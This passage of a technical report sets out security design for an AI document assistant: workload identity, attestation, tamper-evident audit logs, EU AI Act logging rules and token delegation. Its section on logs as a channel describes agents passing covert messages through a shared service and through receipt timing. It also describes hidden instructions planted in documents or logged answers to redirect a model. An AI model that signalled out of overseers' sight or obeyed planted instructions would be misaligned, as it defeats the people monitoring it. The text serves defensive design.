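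*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a rival identity protocol for AI agents. It lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as users of SPIFFE and rates SPIFFE's guarantees above its own for long-running programs in a cluster. Prakash objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist for a single task. This objection has little force for model servers that run for days, but it matters more if the company wants a separate identity for every short-lived agent.

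### How long a stolen key stays useful

Suppose a certificate has a lifetime *L* and the program replaces it after a fraction *r* of that time. A thief who copies the current key at a random moment can use it for between (1 − *r*)*L* and *L*, and on average for (1 − *r*/2)*L*. With replacement at half the lifetime, this gives:

| | Hourly certificate | Yearly certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest useful life | 30 minutes | 182 days |
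| Average useful life | 45 minutes | 274 days |
| Longest useful life | 60 minutes | 365 days |
| Useful life if the company notices after ten days and every service then refuses the certificate at once | At most 60 minutes | 10 days |

If nobody notices the theft, a stolen key with a one-year certificate stays usable 8,760 times as long as one with a one-hour certificate. Detecting the theft quickly narrows the gap, but only if every service checks a list of cancelled certificates. With hourly certificates, the company can do without such a list.

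These figures assume that the thief copies the key and leaves. If he stays on the machine, he can copy each new key as it arrives, so a short lifetime doesn't help. His access can also outlast the certificate, because services check certificates during the handshake, and a connection he opens in minute 59 of a one-hour certificate may stay open all day. TLS 1.3 also allows session tickets to last up to seven days, and a resumed session skips the certificate check. An operator who wants access to end when the certificate expires must also limit the age of connections and tickets.

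Short certificate lifetimes make services more vulnerable to issuer outages. If certificates last one hour and are replaced after 30 minutes, working services begin to fail when the issuer is down for more than 30 minutes.

### Tying the identity to measured code

SPIRE's check relies on the operating system to identify the process making the request, and the company that hosts the runtime may control that system. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design that takes the evidence from the processor instead. The design is for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines in groups of containers called *pods*. By default, each pod runs in its own *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host never has.

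At launch, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, the *measurement* (*m*). The pod generates a key pair inside the encrypted memory and asks an issuing service for a certificate. That service replies with a fresh random number (*n*), and the pod obtains a report signed by the hardware. With *H* for a hash function and *pk* for the pod's public key, the two signed statements are:

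report = Sign\_hardware(*m*, *H*(*pk*), *n*)

certificate = Sign\_issuer(name, *pk*)

Before signing the certificate, the issuer checks that the hardware's key leads back to the manufacturer, that the signature is valid, that *m* is on a list of permitted measurements, that the firmware is recent enough, and that *n* is the number it sent. It also checks that *H*(*pk*) matches the key in the request. Without this check, an attacker could capture a genuine report and use it to get a certificate for their own key. Other services then need to check only the certificate, because the issuer would not have signed it without a matching report.

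The certificates last for hours, and a pod must go through attestation again to renew one. If the operator removes a flawed version from the list, pods running it cannot renew, and they can no longer prove their identity once their certificates expire. Asad and colleagues write that an outage of the issuer would only stop new pods from joining, but an outage that outlasted the existing certificates would stop the old pods too. The design runs two copies of the issuer to make that less likely.

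The measurement does not cover the container image, which holds the application itself, because the pod downloads the image after the processor has taken the measurement. C8s therefore includes either a list of permitted images or a customer's public key in the measured part, and a program inside the pod accepts only images that are on the list or signed by the customer. In a cheaper arrangement, all the pods on a machine share one confidential virtual machine, and only the ordinary Linux kernel separates them. An intruder who breaks the kernel could read the memory of every pod on that machine.

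Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies the same binding to model weights. The encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage, and a key-management service holds the key that decrypts them. The enclave sends the service an attestation document that contains a temporary public key. After checking the document, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so a thief who copies the document and the reply still cannot read the weights.

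Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of several ways to lose this protection. If the key-management service runs in an ordinary cloud account, anyone who takes over an administrator's login can edit its policy and decrypt the weights without an enclave. If an operator retires a flawed enclave but leaves its measurement on the permitted list, an attacker can start the old version and break into it. The parties also can't tell from a measurement what the code does. To find out, they need to read the source code, build it themselves with a process that always gives the same binary, and compare the results.

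C8s still requires trust in the hardware maker. Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's signing keys can forge reports for code that never ran, and a planted or accidental flaw in the chip can expose the memory. C8s also depends on whoever houses the machines not to tamper with them. In a public cloud, this is usually the same company whose software C8s is designed not to trust. Asad and colleagues cite three recent attacks, TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM, in which people with physical access to running hardware defeated current designs. They exclude such attacks from their threat model, and they report no measurements or attack tests of C8s, which their own company develops.

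For the document assistant, attestation is most useful when another company hosts the runtime. If the company owns the machines, attestation protects it from some of its own administrators, but the company has to maintain a list of measurements through every update.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A service that has proved its identity can still make a harmful request. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) gives the example of a login service that is allowed to look up accounts in a user-management service. The user-management service can also create accounts, so an intruder in the login service can create one and keep permanent access, using a valid certificate and a permitted connection. Both operations use the same network port, so a rule about callers and ports cannot tell them apart. Stopping the intruder requires checking the method and path of each request against a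 list of permitted requests.

If the assistant's gateway offers both reading and writing, it needs the same kind of check to stop the retrieval process from writing, which the matrix forbids. Even then, a hijacked runtime could request a contract that the employee had no reason to see. Attestation does not help, because a model server's measurement is the same before and after an intruder exploits a flaw in it.

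Encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, and in many systems the far end is a proxy. Companies often put a proxy at the entrance to a zone to spread requests across servers, and it decrypts every prompt before sending it on over a second connection. In C8s, the entrance proxy runs in its own confidential virtual machine, but it still briefly holds the prompts in readable form. Asad and colleagues offer an alternative in which the client encrypts its request with the pods' public keys. This adds about 64 bytes for each pod that should be able to read the request, or 6.4 kilobytes for 100 pods.

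A proxy inside the zone can be harder to notice. Asad and colleagues describe theirs inconsistently. They write that encrypted connections end at the pod and that no traffic is readable inside a machine, but in their whole-machine arrangement a shared proxy on each machine decrypts the traffic and passes it on. That proxy also holds the certificates of every pod on the machine, so an intruder who controls it can pose as any of those pods.

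A thief with an issuer's signing key can create any identity in that issuer's domain. Asad and colleagues say that a thief with the C8s key could impersonate attested pods from then on, but could not decrypt past traffic or read the memory of running pods. A false certificate is also of little use to a thief who cannot reach the service he wants to deceive. The company could have each service report the certificates it accepts to the audit store. A certificate that the issuer has no record of signing would then be evidence of theft.

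### What mutual TLS costs

Many companies use a *service mesh* so that developers do not have to write TLS code in every program. The mesh routes all traffic through proxies, which handle the certificates and encryption. Each service can have its own proxy, called a sidecar, or all the services on a machine can share one.

Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, measured the overhead of TLS and of the mesh separately. They sent requests to a simple web server that waited 200 milliseconds before each answer, at rates from 320 to 12,800 requests a second. Adding mutual TLS directly to the two programs, with no mesh, raised the 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99% of requests finish) by at most 3%. Processor and memory use rose by up to 100%, though from a low base; at 3,200 requests a second, the client had been using 0.08 of a processor core.

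The meshes add much more latency and processor load. The figures below are for 3,200 requests a second between two machines. Without a mesh, the latency was 0.22 seconds and the server used 0.12 of a core.

| Mesh with mutual TLS | Proxy | Added 99th-percentile latency | Added processor use, server side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | Beside each service | 0.37 s | 0.74 cores |
| Linkerd | Beside each service | 0.08 s | 0.15 cores |
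| Cilium | One per machine | 0.22 s | 0.03 cores |
| Istio Ambient | One per machine | 0.03 s | 0.24 cores |

Istio's proxies cut maximum throughput by 95%, and switching off mutual TLS encryption made little difference. When Bremler Barr and colleagues also stopped the proxies from parsing web requests, throughput rose almost fivefold. Cilium saves some work by not encrypting traffic between programs on the same machine, which matters for security.

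These tests probably understate the overhead of handshakes. Each connection carried two requests a second for five minutes, so if it stayed open, one handshake served about 600 requests. The results also depend heavily on load. *MANATEE* (2026), a paper on software for mobile radio networks, found that Istio added 60–75% to latency compared with no mesh, but this was well below one millisecond.

Mostafaei and Van Liempd got a similar result on parsing. In their tests, having Cilium's proxy inspect web requests tripled latency and processor use, and parsing accounted for 62–77% of the extra latency. Using such a proxy to stop the login service from creating accounts would add this kind of overhead. Their system, Meshlib, moves the check into the receiving program, which has to parse the request anyway. On a benchmark with 126 such rules across 37 services, all on one machine, it had the lowest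 latency of the four systems they compared. But any caller that the network rules admit can then send data straight to the program's parser, and could exploit a flaw there before the check runs. For the gateway, it may be simpler to put reading and writing on separate ports, so that a network rule can distinguish them without parsing requests.

Most of these delays are short compared with the time a model takes to answer. In one of Prakash's tests, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash took about 2.7 seconds in total, judging by his overhead figures. Istio Ambient's 0.03 seconds would add about 1% to that, and Istio's 0.37 seconds about 14%. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls incurs the delay on each one.

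### Work on a common standard

When a proxy ends a TLS connection, the service behind it no longer has proof of who made the call. This is one of the problems addressed by the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS. In one approach from the group's drafts, the caller signs each request with its own key, so the service behind the proxy can still verify who made the call, although the proxy can still read the request.

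Work on extending this to AI agents is at an early stage. Prakash's March 2026 survey covers two relevant Internet-Drafts from the same year, which are working documents that their writers may still change or abandon. Ni and Liu propose a credential that ties an agent's identity to its owner's, which would let the gateway see both the retrieval process and the employee behind a request. Prakash judges that it works between two parties but not along a chain of several. Kasselman and colleagues propose a single model that combines WIMSE, SPIFFE and OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, but Prakash found only a placeholder in the draft's authorization section. A company building the document assistant now would use SPIFFE certificates and mutual TLS between programs, and would have to choose its own way to pass on the employee's permission.

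## How an audit store can be made append-only

Mutual TLS lets the audit store verify which zone sent each entry, but it doesn't protect entries after they arrive. Anyone who administers or takes over the store could delete the record that a program read payroll data, or change the program's name in that record.

Write-once storage prevents changes to old entries, but it is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. A *tamper-evident log* allows changes but makes them detectable, because anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of the log can check whether the old entries are still the same. This works even if the operators are dishonest, but it cannot restore what they delete. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, chose detection because they considered it impractical to stop an untrusted operator from destroying records in its own custody.

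### Storage that rejects changes

S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, offers write-once storage through Object Lock, which AWS describes in *Locking objects with Object Lock*. S3 stores each file as an *object*, and uploading a file under an existing name creates a new version beside the old one. A lock protects a single version. It usually has a *retention period*, which ends on a set date, and one of two modes.

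In *governance mode*, most users cannot delete the version or shorten its retention period, but an administrator can give some users permission to bypass the lock. Their requests must also include a bypass header. Amazon's web console adds this header by default, so a user with the permission can delete the version there in the ordinary way, even by accident.

In *compliance mode*, no user can delete the version before the date, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the retention period, but users with the right permission can lengthen it. A *legal hold* has no end date and can apply with or without a retention period.

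| Lock | When it ends | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On the retention date | Any user with the bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | On the retention date | Nobody, short of deleting the whole AWS account |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | Any user with the legal-hold permission |

The document assistant needs compliance mode, because governance mode would let the administrators whose work the assessor wants to check delete the records. The company should also keep the audit store in a separate AWS account, run by people who don't administer the runtime, because anyone who can delete the account can destroy everything in it. It should first test its retention settings in governance mode, as AWS suggests, because nobody can shorten a retention period once it is set in compliance mode.

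Sometimes the retention end date isn't known when a record arrives. For example, the company might have to keep records until one year after an assessment ends. S3 can hold a version until someone reports that the assessment has ended, then start the one-year period.

An intruder can still mislead a careless reader of a locked file by uploading an altered version on top of it or by adding a *delete marker*, which hides the file from ordinary requests. The original survives in both cases, and an auditor can find it by listing all the versions. Opening the file by name returns only the altered copy or an error.

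The reader also has to trust Amazon, whose software enforces the lock. AWS reports that Cohasset Associates assessed Object Lock for use under the rules of US financial regulators. The assessment is some outside evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't cover how a particular customer has set it up.

### Chaining entries together

Tamper-evident logs depend on *hash functions*, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, the hash stored with each entry also covers the hash before it:

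*Cᵢ* = *H*(*Cᵢ₋₁* ‖ *Xᵢ*)

Here *Xᵢ* is the new entry, *Cᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two. If someone alters entry 3, *C₃* changes, and so does every hash after it. An assessor who saved the latest hash before the change will get a different one when recomputing the chain from the entries. If no hash is saved outside the store, an intruder who controls the store can hide a change by recomputing the chain.

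Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that one old entry belongs to the log, the assessor needs a hash for every entry between it and the fingerprint she saved. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach calculate that checking one entry takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

### Keys that change with every entry

Intruders usually forge the log files of a system they have broken into, as Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021) point out in *SealFS*. Signing each entry with an ordinary key does not prevent this if the key is on the same machine, because the intruder can use it to sign forged entries.

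Bellare and Yee proposed a solution in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey published a detailed logging scheme of this kind in 1999. The program that writes the log replaces its key after every entry. It starts with a secret key *k₀*, and a verifier keeps a copy somewhere else. For each entry, the program computes

*tagᵢ* = MAC(*kᵢ*, *Xᵢ*)

*kᵢ₊₁* = *H*(*kᵢ*)

and then erases *kᵢ*. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. Suppose an intruder takes over just before entry 1,000. He finds *k₁₀₀₀* and can work out all later keys, so he can forge everything from that entry on. But he cannot run the hash function backwards to get *k₉₉₉*, so he has no way to compute a valid tag for an altered entry 999. The verifier starts from *k₀* and can check every tag. This property is known as *forward integrity*.

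This scheme depends on the program erasing its old keys, which is hard if backups or snapshots of the machine's memory exist. The verifier must also be trustworthy, since anyone with *k₀* can forge the whole log. Versions that use public-key signatures avoid this problem, because the verifier needs only a public key.

For the document assistant, changing keys would be most useful for entries that have not yet reached the audit store. If the connection to the store fails for ten minutes, the gateway has to keep new entries on its own disk. An intruder who breaks into the gateway in the ninth minute could delete those entries but couldn't rewrite them unnoticed.

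Crosby and Wallach criticize forward integrity for relying on the log's operator to be honest until a break-in. An operator that wants to mislead an assessor may be dishonest from the first entry. Crosby and Wallach's own design does not require trust in the operator at any point.

### Trees and short proofs

The design uses a *Merkle tree*, in which the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and repeats this until one hash, the *root*, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies the same kind of tree for public logs of web certificates. Website owners search those logs for certificates that an issuer should never have signed.

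In their specification, which is RFC 9162, the hash of an entry *x* is *H*(0 ‖ *x*), and the hash of two nodes is *H*(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. A log of eight entries gives this tree:

```
                    root8
              /               \
          h1234               h5678
         /     \             /     \
      h12       h34       h56       h78
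      / \       / \       / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose entry 3 is the gateway's record of reading a supplier's contract. The assessor has the record and a signed copy of the root, and wants to know whether the record is in the log. The store sends her three hashes: *h4*, *h12* and *h5678*. She then computes

1. *h3* = *H*(0 ‖ record)
2. *h34* = *H*(1 ‖ *h3* ‖ *h4*)
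3. *h1234* = *H*(1 ‖ *h12* ‖ *h34*)
4. *H*(1 ‖ *h1234* ‖ *h5678*)

and compares the last result with *root8*. If the record differs from the logged entry by a single character, the two will not match. The three hashes are an *inclusion proof*, and the assessor did not have to see any of the other seven entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. The assessor saved the log's root, *h1234*, when it had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and the store sends her one hash, *h5678*. She computes *H*(1 ‖ saved root ‖ *h5678*) and compares the result with *root8*. If anyone had altered one of the first four entries since then, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the store could not send any value that would make her result match *root8*.

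The proof is this short because four entries exactly fill the left half of the tree. Proving growth from three entries to eight takes four hashes: *h12*, *h3*, *h4* and *h5678*. The assessor combines the first two to rebuild the old root and uses all four to compute the new one.

Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and an inclusion proof gains one hash. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million entries fit in a tree with 20 levels, and an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes. With 32-byte hashes, that is 640 bytes, compared with about 16 megabytes for the average proof in a hash chain of the same length. A consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, one more than the maximum for an inclusion proof.

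Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tested it on system logs from 13 of their department's servers. They repeated four million real entries 20 times to get a log of 80 million. The rates below are for one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor:

| What the core does | Entries per second |
|---|---|
| Adds each entry, then computes and signs a new root | 1,750 |
| Adds each entry and computes a new root, while other hardware signs | 10,500 |
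| Adds every entry but signs only one root in 16 (estimate) | 17,000 |
| Only adds entries, while other hardware does the rest | 38,000 |

Signing took 83% of the processor time in the first case. These rates are only a rough guide, since the hardware is from 2009 and the prototype used SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit DSA signatures, which a new system should avoid. But even the slowest rate, 1,750 entries a second, would be plenty for the document assistant. At three records per question, it would cover more than 580 questions a second.

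Reading old entries could be a bigger problem. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for random entries from the whole log, which it had to fetch from disk. The tree also nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes, about half of it for searchable attributes, to 14 gigabytes of entries.

Those attributes let an assessor who asks for every payroll read check that the store has not left any out. In Crosby and Wallach's extension of the tree, the program that writes an entry can attach a flag such as "payroll", and every node above a flagged entry also has the flag. The hashes cover the flags too. The store can then skip whole branches in its answer, and the assessor only has to check that none of the skipped branches has the flag.

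Write-once storage and hash trees also work well together. A finished branch of the tree never changes, so the store can write it to locked storage immediately. The lock preserves the entries, and the tree lets an outsider check them without relying on the lock.

### Failures the proofs do not catch

The proofs show that nobody has altered the entries under a given root. An assessor can still be misled about what happened.

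A hijacked agent that does its own logging can leave out an entry, and the remaining entries will still pass every check. In the assistant's matrix, the gateway therefore records each document read, because the agent can only get documents through the gateway. The gateway could also hold the document back until the store returns a signed receipt for the entry. Certificate Transparency uses a similar receipt. A log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. If the log's operator later cannot show that the log contains the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

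Waiting for receipts means the assistant stops working whenever the store does. The gateway could let reads of less sensitive documents go ahead and send their entries later, but a crash could lose some of those entries. Records made at zone crossings can't cover what an agent does entirely inside the runtime zone, such as reading another user's files on the same server.

An append-only log also preserves entries that were false when they were written. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* gives the example of an insider who changes an applicant's score after the model produces it but before anyone records it. The paper proposes signing the score inside the hardware enclave, before it leaves. The signed record also includes hashes of the applicant's original file and of the cleaned-up text that the model received, a measurement of the model and the scoring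 rules, and the time. An auditor can then detect a changed score and has evidence to help check whether someone removed passages from the application before the model received it.

The document assistant could do something similar if the model server signed each answer together with a hash of its prompt. If the application recorded its own hash of the prompt, an auditor could tell whether anything had changed between the application and the server. But like attestation, a signature gives no protection once an intruder has exploited a flaw in the software inside the enclave.

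Cutting off the end of a log is easier than altering the middle, because the beginning of a valid log is itself a valid log. Suppose an intruder reads the payroll at 14:05 and gains control of the store at 14:10. He deletes every entry since 14:04 and restores the root from that time. If the assessor's latest saved root is from 14:00, she will find nothing wrong.

Sending copies of the root outside at regular intervals limits this loss. If the assessor receives one every minute, the intruder can remove about one minute of entries without contradicting a root the assessor already has. A gateway that has a signed receipt for a missing entry can also prove that the entry existed. Writing an entry at fixed intervals, even when nothing happens, makes it possible to tell a quiet hour from one whose entries were deleted.

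If a machine holds its own log entries for a while, an intruder can cut entries off the end without detection even when the keys change, because each remaining entry still has a valid tag. The program can instead keep one running tag over all its entries and overwrite it each time it adds one. To cut the log back to entry 900 undetected, the intruder would need the running tag from that moment, which the program has overwritten.

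The hardest case is a store that shows different histories to different readers. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one for its own staff that records the payroll read and one for the assessor that omits it. Every proof the assessor requests would succeed, because her tree is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their auditing this way. They therefore require users to treat each log as a trusted third party and leave the remedy to other work.

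Readers can guard against this by comparing roots, since two different histories of the same length cannot have the same root. They can exchange roots directly, or the operator can publish each root where everyone gets the same copy. Crosby and Wallach mention newspapers. Alternatively, an outside *witness* can check that each new root is consistent with the last and then sign it, and readers would accept only signed roots. The witness sees only hashes, so the company does not have to disclose the entries. Neither method works if everyone who compares the roots is colluding with the operator, and Crosby and Wallach assume at least one auditor who cannot be corrupted.

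All these remedies require somebody to do the checking. If an auditor checks a random 1% of the roots, a single false root has a 99% chance of going undetected. The chance that 300 false roots all go undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch an operator who cheats regularly than one who cheats once.

### Personal data that someone must later erase

If an employee asks the document assistant about her own sick pay and the audit store permanently records her name and question, the company may be unable to comply with a later duty to erase them. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026), a design for storing the long-term memory of AI agents, lists verifiable audit trails among the things such systems need, and the erasure rules of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation among their obligations.

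The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the permanent log. The log stores a hash of the question, and the question itself goes into an ordinary database where the company can delete it. Anyone could hash a list of likely questions and look for a match, so the program should add a long random number to the question before hashing it and store that number with the question. Once the company has deleted both, nobody can use the remaining hash to guess the question.

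The company could also encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase them. The encrypted entries stay in the log and the proofs still work. This fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key or the readable text. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure is also a legal question.

Crosby and Wallach's flags allow actual deletion. The operator and the auditors agree on a rule for which entries to keep. The store deletes the others but keeps the hashes at the top of each deleted branch, and the flags prove that it deleted nothing the rule protected. In one test, Crosby and Wallach removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree in 14 seconds. After a deletion, the store can no longer give proofs that involve roots from within the deleted stretch, so auditors have to finish with those roots beforehand. The method also needs storage that allows deletion,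 which rules out compliance mode until the retention period ends.

### A log that agents can use to talk

If agents in the runtime zone can both read from and write to the audit store, they can use it to pass messages to each other, even when each runs in a sandbox meant to isolate it. Agents under evaluation did this with another shared service in July 2026. An append-only store would be especially suitable for this because nobody could delete the messages.

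The assistant's matrix stops the runtime from reading the store, but receipts can still leak information. Suppose each receipt gives the entry's position in the log. One agent could trigger 50 entries in a minute to signal a one and none to signal a zero. Another agent could read the signal from the gaps between the positions of its own entries. The log writer should therefore be a separate process that keeps receipts away from the agents and limits how many entries each agent can trigger.

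If the firm uses a language model to assess the records, an agent, or someone who has hijacked it, can also put instructions for that model into a logged answer. Fixed fields and length limits make this harder but cannot prevent it entirely when the model needs to read the full text of answers. Certificate logs also restrict their input, though they do so to prevent a flood of spurious entries that would make the log useless. They accept only certificates that lead back to an approved issuer and may limit the length of the chain.

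### What Article 12 requires

The EU AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for screening job applicants but probably not the document assistant. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after its sale and in use.

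The article sets more specific requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record at least when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require tamper evidence, and it doesn't mention protecting logs from alteration, storing them outside the operator's control or letting an outsider check them. A text file that any administrator can edit could satisfy its wording, although other parts of the Act, such as the cybersecurity rules in Article 15, may require more. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the dates it starts to apply as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I.

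A separate rule, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The rule applies only to logs under the provider's control. A company choosing a retention period for locked storage therefore has to consider both the minimum and any duty to erase data sooner.

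Technical standards may fill some of the gaps in Article 12. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, has a clause titled "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", where a requirement for tamper evidence would naturally fit. The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished.

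## How authority is passed between zones, and where that goes wrong

When an employee asks the document assistant about a contract, her permission to read that contract has to be passed from the application to the runtime, and then to the gateway. Certificates prove which program is calling at each step, but not whose permission it is using. This matters because a program that serves many people usually has wider access than any one of them.

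### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this problem its name. Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. A compiler in a directory called SYSX wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the billing file, BILL, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open BILL, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

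The obvious repairs don't work. Rejecting every output file in SYSX would turn away users with a legitimate right to write there, and rejecting BILL by name would require someone to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when the staff added the licence.

While the compiler was running, the operating system let it write any file that either the user's permissions or the licence covered. It should have allowed the debugging output only under the user's permissions, and the statistics only under the licence. Both requests came from the compiler, so no rule about the caller could have told them apart. A safe check also has to consider whom the caller is acting for.

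Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions for operations other than opening files worked differently. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that identify an object and give permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler. Hardy adds that capability systems turned out smaller than the systems they replaced, though his own company built one.

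AI agents are especially exposed to this problem because they often take file and recipient names from text that strangers may have written.

### Acting as someone and acting for someone

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation. In *impersonation*, a service presents itself as the user, and the receiving service cannot tell the two apart. In *delegation*, the service keeps its own identity and shows that it is acting for the user.

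If the retrieval process impersonated an employee, the gateway would record that she had opened a contract herself. An auditor could not tell whether she or a hijacked runtime had read it, and the gateway could not apply a stricter rule to programs than to people. The assistant's matrix requires the gateway to record both the employee and the caller, so the retrieval process needs to use delegation instead.

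### The rule, and four ways to ask for folder C

Let *Sᵢ* be the authority that a request carries at step *i*. Attenuation then means that

*Sᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Sᵢ*

at every step, so the last service in a chain can never have more authority than the first one passed on. When a request reaches its destination, the authority that counts is

*E* = *U* ∩ *V* ∩ *Z*

where *U* is what the user may do, *V* is what the calling service may do, and *Z* is the most that the receiving zone will ever allow from that direction.

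Suppose the document store has four folders, A to D. The employee may read only folder A, but the assistant may read all four because it serves the whole company. The gateway never lets the runtime read folder D. A hidden instruction in a document makes the runtime ask for folder C.

*E* = {A} ∩ {A, B, C, D} ∩ {A, B, C} = {A}

The gateway should refuse. If it left out the employee's set, the result would be {A, B, C} and the runtime would get the file.

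| What the runtime presents | Folder C | Folder A | What an intruder in the runtime gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own token, unchanged | Gateway refuses, if it checks her rights | Gateway allows; its record names only her | Use of her token at any service that accepts it |
| The assistant's own credential | Gateway allows | Gateway allows; its record names only the assistant | Folders A to C, whoever is asking |
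| A narrower token obtained by exchange | Gateway refuses | Gateway allows; its record can name both | Folder A until the token expires |
| A token with added restrictions | Gateway refuses | Gateway allows; its record names whoever the token names | Folder A within the restrictions |

In a common variation on the second row, the runtime uses the assistant's credential and adds the employee's name to each request, and the gateway filters by that name. This is less safe than it looks, because a hijacked runtime can write any name. The name adds protection only if a party outside the runtime has signed it.

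The intersection applies to work that a service does for a user. The gateway also writes audit records, which no employee may do, and a nightly program may need to read every folder to build the search index. Like writing the compiler's statistics, these tasks need the service's own authority. Giving each task a separate identity prevents employees' requests from using that authority.

### Exchanging a token

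OAuth, the standard family behind the third row, uses an *authorization server* to issue tokens. In a token exchange, the retrieval process sends this server the token it received with the request, proof of its own identity, the name of the service it wants to call and the permission it needs. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with fields such as these:

| Field | Value in the example |
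|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | The employee |
| Actor (`act`) | The retrieval process |
| Audience (`aud`) | The gateway |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read folder A |
| Expiry (`exp`) | One minute after issue |

The audience field stops anyone from using the token at another service, if services check it. The actor field makes this a delegation. The token that came with the employee's request may also have a `may_act` field listing who may act for her, and the server can refuse anyone else.

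Jones and colleagues define a format for exchanging tokens but leave much of the exchange's safety to local policy. The server may issue a narrower token, but the format does not require it to. Proof of the caller's identity is also optional, and without it a thief can trade one stolen token for others. A developer can also request more access than intended, because every scope in a request applies at every service the request names. A program that requests "read" and "write" at both the gateway and the audit store is requesting four permissions, even if it only needs to read from one and write to the other.

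Each exchange adds a call to the authorization server, which becomes another service that every zone depends on.

### Tying a token to a private key

RFC 8705, another OAuth standard, makes tokens sender-constrained by using the certificates that services already have for mutual TLS. The authorization server puts a hash of the caller's certificate in the token, and the gateway checks that it matches the certificate the caller presents when connecting. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it, because opening that connection also requires the certificate's private key.

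The same check prevents careless forwarding. If the application's token contains the hash of the application's certificate, the runtime cannot pass it to the gateway as its own and has to exchange it.

Certificate-bound tokens need extra engineering. If a proxy ends the TLS connection, it has to check the token against the certificate or pass on the certificate's details. If programs replace their certificates every 30 minutes, a token also stops working when its holder reconnects with a new one. Binding tokens to certificates also doesn't stop an intruder who controls the retrieval process and can use its key.

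### Adding restrictions without asking the issuer

*Macaroons*, which Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, allow whoever holds a token to narrow it without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and computes a checksum over the token's identifier. Each restriction then produces a new checksum, with the previous one as its key:

*t₀* = MAC(*k*, identifier)

*t₁* = MAC(*t₀*, "folder A only")

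*t₂* = MAC(*t₁*, "before 10:05")

The application passes on the identifier, both restrictions and *t₂*, but keeps *t₀* and *t₁* to itself. The runtime can add a third restriction, such as limiting access to a single contract. It would need *t₁* to remove the second restriction, and it cannot compute *t₁* from *t₂*. The gateway has *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the request meets every restriction.

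Prakash objects that any service able to verify a macaroon can also forge one, because both require the same secret key. This matters little for the assistant if only the gateway verifies tokens for its own folders, because the gateway already controls access to those folders. The objection is stronger when several gateways share a key.

Biscuit, a newer token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Prakash's protocol uses it for longer chains, in which each service adds a signed block that may only narrow the permission. In Prakash's measurements, each block took 340 to 380 bytes, so five would add less than two kilobytes to a request. Verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond.

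In both formats, the first token sets the limit on access. If the application starts from the assistant's permission for folders A to D, it must work out the employee's rights itself and add the correct restriction. It is safer to start from a token that already covers only her folders.

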